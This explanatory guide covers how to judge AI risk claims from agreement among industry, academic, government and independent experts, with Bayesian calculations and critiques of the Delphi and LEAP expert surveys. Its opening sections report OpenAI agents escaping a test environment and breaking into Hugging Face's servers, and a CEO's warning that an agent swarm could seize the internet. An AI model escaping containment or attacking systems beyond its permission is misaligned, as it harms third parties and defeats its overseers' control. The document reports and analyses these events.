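# How to weigh cross-sector agreement when judging whether an AI risk claim is credible

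## What cross-sector agreement is and why it might count as evidence

Cross-sector agreement on an AI risk means that experts in several sectors, such as AI companies, universities and government agencies, give similar answers to the same question about it. People often take this agreement as a sign that a warning is more than hype, because few of them can test a claim about advanced AI themselves, but they can look up who believes it.

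One such warning came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Amodei worried a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could, within six to twelve months, seize the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He started from an incident in which models from Anthropic's rival OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

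A reader at home cannot check this. The incident was driven by an internal model that OpenAI had not released, and whether a swarm could hold the internet depends on details of network engineering. Asking specialists does not settle it quickly either. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks a takeover of the entire internet is nearly impossible, and Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage. Whether the warning is hype depends partly on what "hype" means and partly on whose agreement would count as evidence.

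### The four sectors

The simplest way to sort experts is by main employer. Industry covers people at companies that build AI or sell something connected with it, such as security software. Academia covers university staff. Government covers people at ministries, regulators, security agencies and state testing bodies. Independent experts include nonprofit staff, freelance researchers and forecasters. Sorted this way, Dhamani and Madduluri both belong to industry, so their dispute is within one sector and doesn't show what academics or officials think.

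Some experts don't fit neatly into one sector. A professor who consults for an AI lab counts as an academic, because the university is the main employer, and a nonprofit that takes money from a lab counts as independent. Neither label implies neutrality. The rule only gives each expert one category that anyone can look up, so whoever does the sorting should note the consulting fee or grant beside the name. Research projects have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey team counts as academic, even though the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

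A newer hard case comes from Amodei's essay, in which he promised outside safety evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Franzen reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said within hours that his company would do the same. Such evaluators would still be independent in the sense that they would not be on the company's payroll, but they would depend on the company for the access that lets them know far more than other outsiders.

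### Risk claims, credibility and hype

A risk claim is a statement that AI causes, or will cause, a given harm, with a size and a date where possible. Amodei's claim specifies a seized internet, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a timeframe of six to twelve months. Many well-known warnings are less specific. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which urged the world to give preventing human extinction by AI the same kind of priority as preventing nuclear war and pandemics. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, lists Amodei and Altman among the signatories. The sentence includes a harm and a priority but no probability or year, so it is hard to see what would show it to be wrong. The stated size of a harm can also change when others report it. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries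 about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, gives the damage in Amodei's warning as billions of dollars, but the essay's figure is hundreds of billions.

A risk claim is credible when the available evidence makes it probable enough to matter for a decision. This requires less than proof, and how probable the claim must be depends on the stakes. For example, even a one-in-ten chance of a blackout may justify a backup generator.

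Hype is a claim stated more strongly than its evidence allows, usually to someone's advantage. Scholars define it in different ways. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. That definition works well for a product on sale today, but it would count nearly every warning about a future model as hype, including the ones that come true. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (2022), the philosopher Kristen Intemann defines hype more loosely, as inappropriate exaggeration, and argues that it can occur without a false statement or any wish to deceive. Her example is press coverage of a 2016 stem cell trial in stroke patients. The trial had eighteen patients and could test only safety, but the headline described "stunned"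 researchers and a patient whom the experiment had helped to walk, so readers would naturally conclude that the treatment worked.

Intemann is concerned with exaggeration of a technology's benefits, but warnings can also exaggerate what a technology can do. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds the hype it attacks. US Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion recognition software would let governments pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. The paper objects that this concedes the vendors' main selling point, that the software can read emotions at all. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues, following the philosopher Placani, that people who pass on inflated claims help to create the hype. An academic or official who repeats a company's warning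 may therefore be amplifying it without adding evidence.

A claim can be exaggerated and still be partly true. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, said Anthropic's model Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later retracted this in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He had reasoned that Mythos could find serious unknown flaws in the main browsers and operating systems, that top state hacking groups can do much the same, and that those groups can get into almost any ordinary device. But finding flaws is different from chaining enough of them together to get in, iPhones are very hard to break into, and Anthropic had not published enough to settle the matter. Wiblin still held that AI had become a huge problem for computer security and called for a major response. Anyone who dismissed his original statement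 as hype would also have rejected this broader claim, which he still had reason to believe.

The same goes for broader warnings. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News for *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that existential risk gets media hype out of proportion to its likelihood. But all the analysts in that article accepted that AI could do some kind of substantial harm.

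### The argument from agreement

The case for treating agreement as evidence runs as follows:

1. Experts in the four sectors have different information and different interests.
2. If the risk claim were false, people so differently placed would be unlikely all to endorse it.
3. Experts in all four sectors do endorse it.
4. So the risk claim is probably true.

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of when a scientific consensus is a sign of knowledge. In his review of the debate, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Boaz Miller describes Aviezer Tucker's view that shared knowledge best explains an agreement when nobody coerced the group, the group is large, and its members have nothing else in common that could account for the agreement, such as an ideology or a joint interest. As in a controlled experiment, ruling out the other shared factors leaves shared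 knowledge as the likely cause.

Miller uses a hypothetical example to show why the spread of interests matters even when the evidence looks good. Scientists all agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, citing population studies, studies in living organisms and laboratory studies of cells. If tobacco companies paid for every one of those studies, the conclusion could easily be false. Miller would want to see publicly funded researchers, and both smokers and non-smokers, among those who agree. Jacob Stegenga disagrees, because he thinks rigorous methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose and that too much diversity gets in their way. Stegenga may be right about scientists, but an outsider who cannot judge the studies can still find out who paid for them. That is a practical reason for outsiders to start by asking, as Miller does, whether those who agree have different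 interests.

Wiblin made a version of the argument about Mythos. He said that people in security, finance, software and government who had seen more than the public were talking and acting as though Anthropic's claims were sound. He also listed other possible explanations, such as nondisclosure agreements or a wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and left the question open.

There are other doubts like his, because each premise can fail. The experts may be addressing different claims. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, told Ortutay that the OpenAI agents did what their training had taught them to do and that the security around them was lax. That is an objection to calling them "rogue" and has little bearing on whether a swarm could seize the internet, so it would be a mistake to count him for or against Amodei's claim. Experts may even agree that nobody knows. Veiga notes that the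 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control over AI "unusually ambiguous".

They may also share a source, which would make their information less varied than their job titles suggest. Peter Slattery of MIT, one of the analysts in the ABC News article, also co-wrote the survey by Saeri and colleagues, so a reader who treated the article and the survey as unconnected would count him twice.

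People in different sectors may also agree because each has a separate reason to make the claim, whether or not it is true. Miller points out that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions all reject homosexuality, though they disagree on the most basic doctrine, and that this accidental agreement gives their view no support. Different interests make agreement stronger evidence only if they would lead people to make different claims. An executive who wants rivals to slow down and an official who wants a bigger budget have different motives, but both could lead to the same warning.

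### Bayes' rule and the naive calculation

Even if all the premises hold, "probably true" does not follow from them alone. It also depends on how plausible the claim was before anyone endorsed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the two together. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

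**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as measuring how far the hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". If an expert would issue the same warning whether or not the claim is true, the warning has a ratio of 1 and gives no reason to change our confidence in the claim, however eminent the expert is.

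*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy. A test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

Now put a risk claim in place of the illness and four sectors in place of the test. Suppose the odds beforehand are again 1 to 4. Suppose also that each sector endorses the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so that each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. Multiplying the ratios gives:

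| Sectors that endorse the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None consulted yet | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two | 9 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three | 27 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Four | 81 | 81 to 4, about 20 to 1 | 95% |

Four rather weak endorsements have raised a claim from probably false to very probably true. This is the most persuasive form of the argument from agreement, and it explains why a statement with logos from different sectors can impress people so much.

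The 95% figure assumes that the four sectors' endorsements are fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that multiplying likelihoods is legitimate when the pieces of evidence are probabilistically independent given the hypothesis. Here, this means that an endorsement from industry makes one from academia no more likely given that the claim is false, and also no more likely given that it is true. If all four sectors relayed the same report, their endorsements would have a combined likelihood ratio of only 3, and the probability would be 43%.

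The other inputs matter nearly as much, and the 0.6 and 0.2 are only illustrative. If experts endorsed false claims with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, each ratio would fall to 1.5 and the final probability to about 56%. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99, as an extraordinary one might, would reach only 45% after all four endorsements at the original strength. Unanimity should be fairly rare even for true claims, since on these numbers all four sectors would endorse a true claim only about 13% of the time.

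### Where expert views come from

The calculation treats an endorsement as a simple yes, but a sector's views come in several forms, some more informative than others.

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers describe these figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The panel came from industry, academia, government and civil society, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*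 (2026). The headline averages pool all the experts, so they do not show whether the sectors agree with one another.

A forecasting panel asks its members for probabilities of specific events, and the organisers can score these once the outcomes are known. Some panels include superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In one such exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to Saeri and colleagues, though scoring is of little help with such a long-range forecast.

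A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do under set conditions, so its results are closer to direct evidence than to opinion. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. Readers need to consider the test conditions along with the result. Sabin notes that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety classifiers for this test.

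Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have technical staff who test AI models and study their risks. Wiblin wrote that the British institute's analysis of Mythos was broadly consistent with Anthropic's claims but more measured, especially about the model's ability to break into well-defended systems.

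## Canvassing experts in each sector

The calculation with Bayes' rule treats each sector as having a single view. In practice, someone has to choose which people answer for academia or government, and other people might give a different answer. Canvassing means asking a chosen set of experts for their views in a planned way. It involves much the same decisions whether you mail a thousand people or phone a dozen, and anyone checking a published survey can go through those decisions in the same order.

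Most of the examples here come from two large exercises, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a monthly forecasting survey that the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody licenses experts on AI risk, so the organisers have to define who counts as one. Saeri and colleagues looked for people with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions concerning harms from AI. To pass the screening questions, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Murphy and colleagues instead looked for the people whom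 policymakers, their likely audience, would be most inclined to consult. That gave them highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes.

These definitions let in different people. An eminent economist who has never written about AI's harms could join LEAP but would probably fail the Delphi study's screening, while a bank's AI risk manager could pass the screening but never be invited to join LEAP. Choosing people who work on harms also favors those who believe the harms are real, since few people spend two years working on a danger they don't believe in.

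Choosing experts by eminence reduces that tilt but brings in people who know AI well without knowing much about the harm. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the concern could also come first, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

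Judging a specific risk claim usually takes two kinds of knowledge. Whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen depends on what the model can do and on what makes pathogens hard to produce, and few people know both. Saeri and colleagues asked participants to rate only those of the 24 risks they said they knew. But one category combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical and other weapons, so a malware expert could end up rating the chance of a bioweapon catastrophe. Someone canvassing opinion on a single claim can do better by asking each person which part of the problem they know and reporting the answers on each part separately.

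### Where the names come from

A survey's sampling frame, the list of people who may be invited, is most trustworthy when it was compiled for another purpose, such as a list of conference authors, because nobody got onto it by worrying about AI. Murphy and colleagues relied largely on lists of this kind: highly cited authors, people with top-rated papers at AI conferences, a standing panel of US economists, contributors to large AI models and the staff of policy institutes. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, some of whom may have been listed because of their warnings.

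Such lists seldom yield enough volunteers. Organisers then turn to snowball sampling, in which participants suggest colleagues, or to self-nomination, in which anyone who meets the criteria can sign up. Saeri and colleagues used both, along with their own database and appeals through professional networks. They could track invitations only for the database and the snowballing. Those invitations reached 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. By subtraction, about 109 of the 272 participants (40%) came through self-nomination or the professional networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the appeals and didn't respond.

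Both methods tend to over-represent worried experts. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 experts in a field are seriously worried about a risk. If 30% of the worried experts sign up and only 10% of the rest do, the sample contains 60 worried people and 80 others. The share of seriously worried experts would then be 43% in the survey, compared with 20% in the field. If each participant recommends one like-minded colleague, the sample doubles to 280 and looks more convincing, but the figure stays at 43%.

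Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer may be more concerned than experts in general. LEAP's organisers could measure a similar effect because they had information about both the people they invited and those who responded. About 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk.

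Recommendations from participants also need screening. LEAP's participants proposed 172 more people to invite, who had to fit one of the panel's existing categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for PhD students and other junior researchers). This rule excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled, and it screened for standing rather than opinion. A better safeguard is to record how each participant was recruited and compare the groups' answers. If people who nominated themselves answer much as people from the original list do, the recruitment did little to bias the results.

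### How to record affiliation

An expert's sector is that of their main employer, but people change jobs. Murphy and colleagues used the current affiliation each expert reported on enrolling, so a computer scientist found through academic papers who now worked at a leading AI lab counted as industry. This is sensible because the current employer has the most influence over what someone can see and say, but it loses information. A researcher who left a lab for a university last month counts as an academic, yet may still own the lab's shares and be bound by its confidentiality agreement. So the record should list recent employers and shareholdings as well as fees and grants.

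Many of the Delphi study's panellists became co-authors of the paper, but their listed affiliations can reveal little about their interests. More than thirty co-authors list only "Independent", which could mean a consultant with corporate clients, a retired official or someone who prefers not to name an employer. Two others work for the study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which matters to anyone sorting the panel by interest. Saeri and colleagues state that nobody with competing interests took part in the design or analysis, and two people could hardly have moved the averages of so large a panel.

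Some ties span all four sectors. Murphy and colleagues counted people as affiliated with effective altruism if they or their employer had received money connected with it, if they publicly endorsed it or identified with it, or if they worked on AI safety or existential risk. The test is deliberately broad, to give an upper bound on affiliation. A professor, a lab employee and a think tank researcher can all meet it without their sector labels revealing this. LEAP itself received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement.

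### How many people each sector needs

For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage is at most about 100/√n percentage points. A hundred people give a margin of 10 points either way, 25 people give 20, and nine people give 33. To compare two sectors, with n₁ and n₂ people, the margin on the difference is about

**100 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)**

so a canvass needs roughly 50 people in each sector to detect a difference of 20 points. These are best cases, because samples of experts are hardly ever random.

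Few surveys of AI experts come close to this in every sector. The Delphi study's breakdown by type of organisation covers 227 of its 272 participants, of whom 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and only nine at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced models. The margin of error on the difference between academics and frontier company employees is therefore about 35 points, so if 50% of the academics and 80% of the company employees endorsed a claim, the gap could still be chance. Even fewer people rated any one risk. For example, 84 participants rated cyberattacks and weapons, and if they had the same mix as the panel, only about four were officials and three worked at frontier companies.

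Very small samples can produce rankings that look more exact than they are. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research on importance and on how much progress $10 million could buy. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and 29 of the areas received too few ratings to rank. The top-ranked area, predicting the new abilities that appear as models grow, had a perfect 5 for importance from only three people. If one more respondent had rated its importance at 3, it would have fallen level with the area in fifth place. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional. They recruited mainly researchers who had written key papers in the listed areas, which may help explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

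A small sample can still reveal a large difference. Field asked how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which is about ten people if the base is 111, or eight if it is 86, a base that fits the published percentages better. Even with eight people, so wide a gap is unlikely to be chance. However, most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the survey, so the result is much stronger evidence about that group than about safety researchers elsewhere. Recruitment can also determine the average. The whole sample averaged 3.13, but a panel split evenly between these academics and these safety researchers would have averaged 2.42.

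If only a handful of people from a sector take part, it is better to treat their answers as interviews and report their reasons. Percentages would suggest false precision and may identify someone. Only one of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents gave government as their main affiliation, so a separate average for government would have revealed that person's answers.

### People who do not reply

Most experts don't complete the surveys they are sent. The completion rate was 20% for the Delphi study's tracked invitations and about 10% for both O'Brien and colleagues and Field. Suppose 20% of the experts on a list reply, and 60% of those who reply endorse a claim. Support across the whole list could then be anywhere from 12%, if none of the nonrespondents agree, to 92%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but any estimate in between depends on an assumption about the experts who didn't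 reply.

Organisers can reduce the problem by sending reminders, paying experts, and inviting more of them where few have replied. O'Brien and colleagues sent reminders and approached a further 45 people in areas with few ratings. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys. Organisers can also compare those who replied with those they invited, if they have information about both groups. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups had similar levels of experience and that the top computer scientists in each had broadly similar citation counts. The large differences were in ties to effective altruism and in employment at the leading AI labs, where 18% of the invitees worked but only 8% of the respondents.

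They then corrected for these differences by weighting. In the simplest version, each respondent with ties to effective altruism counts as 14/28, or half a person, and each respondent from a leading lab counts as 18/8, or two and a quarter people. Raking, a method common in opinion polling, adjusts the weights for each trait in turn until the sample roughly matches the list on all of them. After raking, the shares were 12% and 16%, close to the targets, and LEAP's main results had hardly changed.

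That is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists did not drive LEAP's results. It is less reassuring about the labs, because weighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't, and the employees with the most to reveal may have been the most likely to refuse. Of the 1,640 people from industry on LEAP's full list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 96 of the 881 policy specialists (11%).

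The surveys do not establish why people refused. Heavy workloads must account for some refusals, but secrecy is another likely cause. Lab employees usually sign confidentiality agreements, and officials may need permission to speak or may work with classified material. Secrecy also limits the answers people give. A lab employee who can't mention unreleased test results may be able to say little more than a well-read outsider, so counting the answer as inside information would overrate it. Anonymity eases the fear of being named but doesn't release anyone from a contract. Former employees can often speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the canvasser should note when they left. For government, published assessments by testing bodies can partly make up for what officials can't say, but they should be read as the agency's approved position rather than the private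 views of its staff.

### Which format to use

A one-off survey is the cheapest way to ask many people the same question, and it allows a direct comparison between sectors. But respondents have no chance to discover that they have misread a question, and the results go out of date. O'Brien and colleagues closed their survey in March 2025, and when they published in May, they noted that new reasoning models had already raised problems their questions did not cover. Murphy and colleagues add that many earlier surveys paid people the same regardless of accuracy, so respondents could use a forecast to express a wish or a fear.

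The open-ended canvass, which the Pew Research Center and Elon University have used for many years, asks experts a broad question and invites them to explain their answer in their own words. For a 2018 report on AI, 979 people were asked whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030, and 63% expected that it would. Pew warned that the respondents were not a random sample and represented only themselves. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of expert opinion. The written answers are more useful because they bring out arguments that survey designers might not have thought to ask about, which makes an open-ended round a good way to prepare a closed questionnaire.

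Experts in a Delphi study learn from one another anonymously, so a famous name carries no extra weight. But that learning makes their agreement harder to interpret. If lab employees and academics disagree in the first round and agree in the third, they may have corrected a misunderstanding or drifted towards the middle. The first-round answers are better evidence of what the sectors believed independently.

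A forecasting panel that questions the same people over months or years can show how their views change, and scoring their forecasts can reveal who forecasts well. But these panels are expensive, participants drop out, and the questions that can be scored soon are often only loosely related to the catastrophes people most want to know about.

Structured elicitation is used to get specific numerical estimates from smaller groups. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first researches the question and makes a private estimate, usually with a lowest and highest plausible value. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. Discussion clears up ambiguous wording better than written comments, but a confident speaker may sway the rest.

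The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. The organiser includes calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten calibration questions, the ranges of an expert who judges uncertainty well should contain about nine of the true values. The chance that such an expert's ranges would contain four or fewer is about one in 7,000, so an expert who does that badly gets little or no weight. Among those who pass, experts who give narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

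For AI risk, it is hard to find calibration questions that resemble the risk question itself. Someone who can predict next quarter's benchmark scores may have no special insight into the chance of an engineered pandemic. Cooke's weighting can also give one or two people most of the influence over the result, which is fine for producing a single estimate but of no use for showing whether four sectors agree.

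### A negotiated report

The International AI Safety Report requires experts to produce a common text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts. The writers keep control of the content, whereas governments approve the summaries of the best-known climate reports line by line.

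In this drafting process, many critics review each statement, and the result contains evidence and argument that wouldn't fit in a questionnaire. But the process makes agreement hard to measure. A contributor may accept a sentence because they think it is true, because it is vague enough to accept, or because their objection isn't worth another week of drafting.

The report records dissent mainly by describing disagreements in the text. The January 2025 edition, for example, explained that some experts thought a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it moderately likely but severe enough to deserve attention. It did not give the size of each group or show whether lab employees and academics belonged to different ones. The report is therefore strong evidence that its statements survived expert criticism, but much weaker evidence of how many experts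 in each sector hold a given view.

### The MIT and University of Queensland Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts from 37 countries, although 79% of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language guide to the study, lists national policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, and risk specialists from banks and other large companies among the participants. The industry figures mostly reflect companies that do not build frontier models, which had 30 participants, compared with nine from frontier companies.

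Before the first round, six experts tried out the questionnaire while thinking aloud. They objected that the $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was too low, since some AI-related harms may already exceed it every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the next level down ending at $10 billion, accepting that a loss of $50 billion would fit neither level.

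In September 2025, each expert rated the risks they knew. To rate severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, which let them express uncertainty. They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, and could explain their ratings in writing.

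In October the experts saw charts of the group's answers, the anonymous comments, and an AI-written summary of those comments, and could revise their ratings. The third round, in November, repeated the process. To save time, the researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which may also have made it easier to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings people cannot understand.

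The study defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median (middle) rating, with a minimum share falling exactly on it. The paper gives that minimum as more than 60% in its methods section but more than 50% in its supplement. The researchers applied this rule only to vulnerability and responsibility. They did not test for consensus on severity, and they report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Anyone who cites the study's estimates of catastrophic risk as a consensus is therefore claiming more than the study does.

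### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

At launch, LEAP had 339 experts who had completed at least one of its first three surveys. Its organisers sorted them by field as well as employer, so its groups do not match the four sectors exactly. The closest comparison with the Delphi study looks like this:

| Sector | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 39, including 9 at frontier AI companies | 76, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
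| Academia | 102 | Most of the 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, including 95 professors |
| Government | 12 | No separate group |
| Independent | 74, at other research bodies and other organisations | Most of the 119 policy experts |
| Not in the breakdown | 45 | None |

LEAP covers industry much better, but its results are not evidence of what governments think. Its policy experts come mainly from think tanks and research institutes, such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI, so counting them as government officials would be a mistake.

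Each month the experts receive five or six questions, with background information and a statement of exactly how the organisers will determine the answer. For a quantity, such as the share of US electricity that AI will use in 2030, they give a middle estimate, a low estimate that they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high estimate that they think has a 25% chance of being too low. They also explain their reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by only 4% between the second and third.

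Some of the money depends on accuracy. The organisers award it with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would earn less on average by exaggerating, because the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

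Two comparison groups answer the same questions. One consists of 60 superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. The other is 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population. If experts and superforecasters agree, the experts' answers are less likely to reflect only the habits of their profession. If the public gives the same answer too, the question may not have tested expert knowledge. The organisers plan to run LEAP for at least three years and to repeat questions from the second year.

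### How a LEAP result went wrong

The first survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues reported one of its most quotable results as the answer to a different question. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

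A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem in comments on the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and compared it to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert would answer 23% whether they were almost certain or quite unsure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid".

A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. A simplified version of the argument takes an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is

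**0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%**

So an expert who believed the chance was 23% should have answered 36%, because LEAP penalised squared errors, which makes the average the best answer. If LEAP had penalised absolute errors instead, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned like this. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were being asked. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. A footnote in the paper described a third version of the question, which asked for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. titotal argues that if the authors could mix up the three versions, many respondents probably did too. Correcting the report therefore could not fix the data.

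The institute's researchers chose the wording so that the forecasts could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can count how many panellists choose each option. The researchers also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points, and suggests asking each expert directly for a probability and adding a separate question that can be scored.

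Bouchard also objected that experts who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no slower option to choose, a problem that better wording of the result would not fix. Even that scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032.

Within about a month the institute had corrected both the paper and the launch post, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But a copy of the paper on another website still gives the 23% as a probability, and so does an automatically generated summary in the comments under the corrected *Introducing LEAP*.

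## Checking that the sectors agree on the same claim

LEAP's experts all received the same question, but some of them probably interpreted it differently. The risk of a mismatch is greater when comparing a survey of academics with an open letter from executives and a government report, because nobody tried to ask those groups the same question. So before counting how many sectors agree, it helps to write down exactly what each one agreed to.

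### The steps of a risk claim

A claim that people will misuse AI to cause serious harm usually contains five smaller claims:

1. Capability: a model can do the harmful task.
2. Uplift: people do better at the task with the model than without it.
3. Use: someone will use the model this way.
4. Harm: damage of a stated size follows by a stated date.
5. Policy: a particular response is warranted.

For accidents, the question that replaces uplift and use is whether people will rely on the system where its failure would hurt someone. Capability sometimes needs to be split further, because finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different tasks.

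Experts can accept any of these steps and reject the next. Take the claim that by 2031 criminals using AI voice cloning will steal more than $20 billion a year from Americans. A bank's fraud analyst and a university criminologist might give these (invented) probabilities, each assuming that the steps above it hold:

| Step | Bank analyst | Criminologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI can imitate a relative's voice well enough to fool people by phone | 99% | 99% |
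| Fraudsters steal more with it than with their existing methods | 80% | 50% |
| Fraudsters adopt it widely | 90% | 60% |
| Losses pass $20 billion a year by 2031 | 40% | 5% |
| The whole claim (all four multiplied) | 28.5% | 1.5% |

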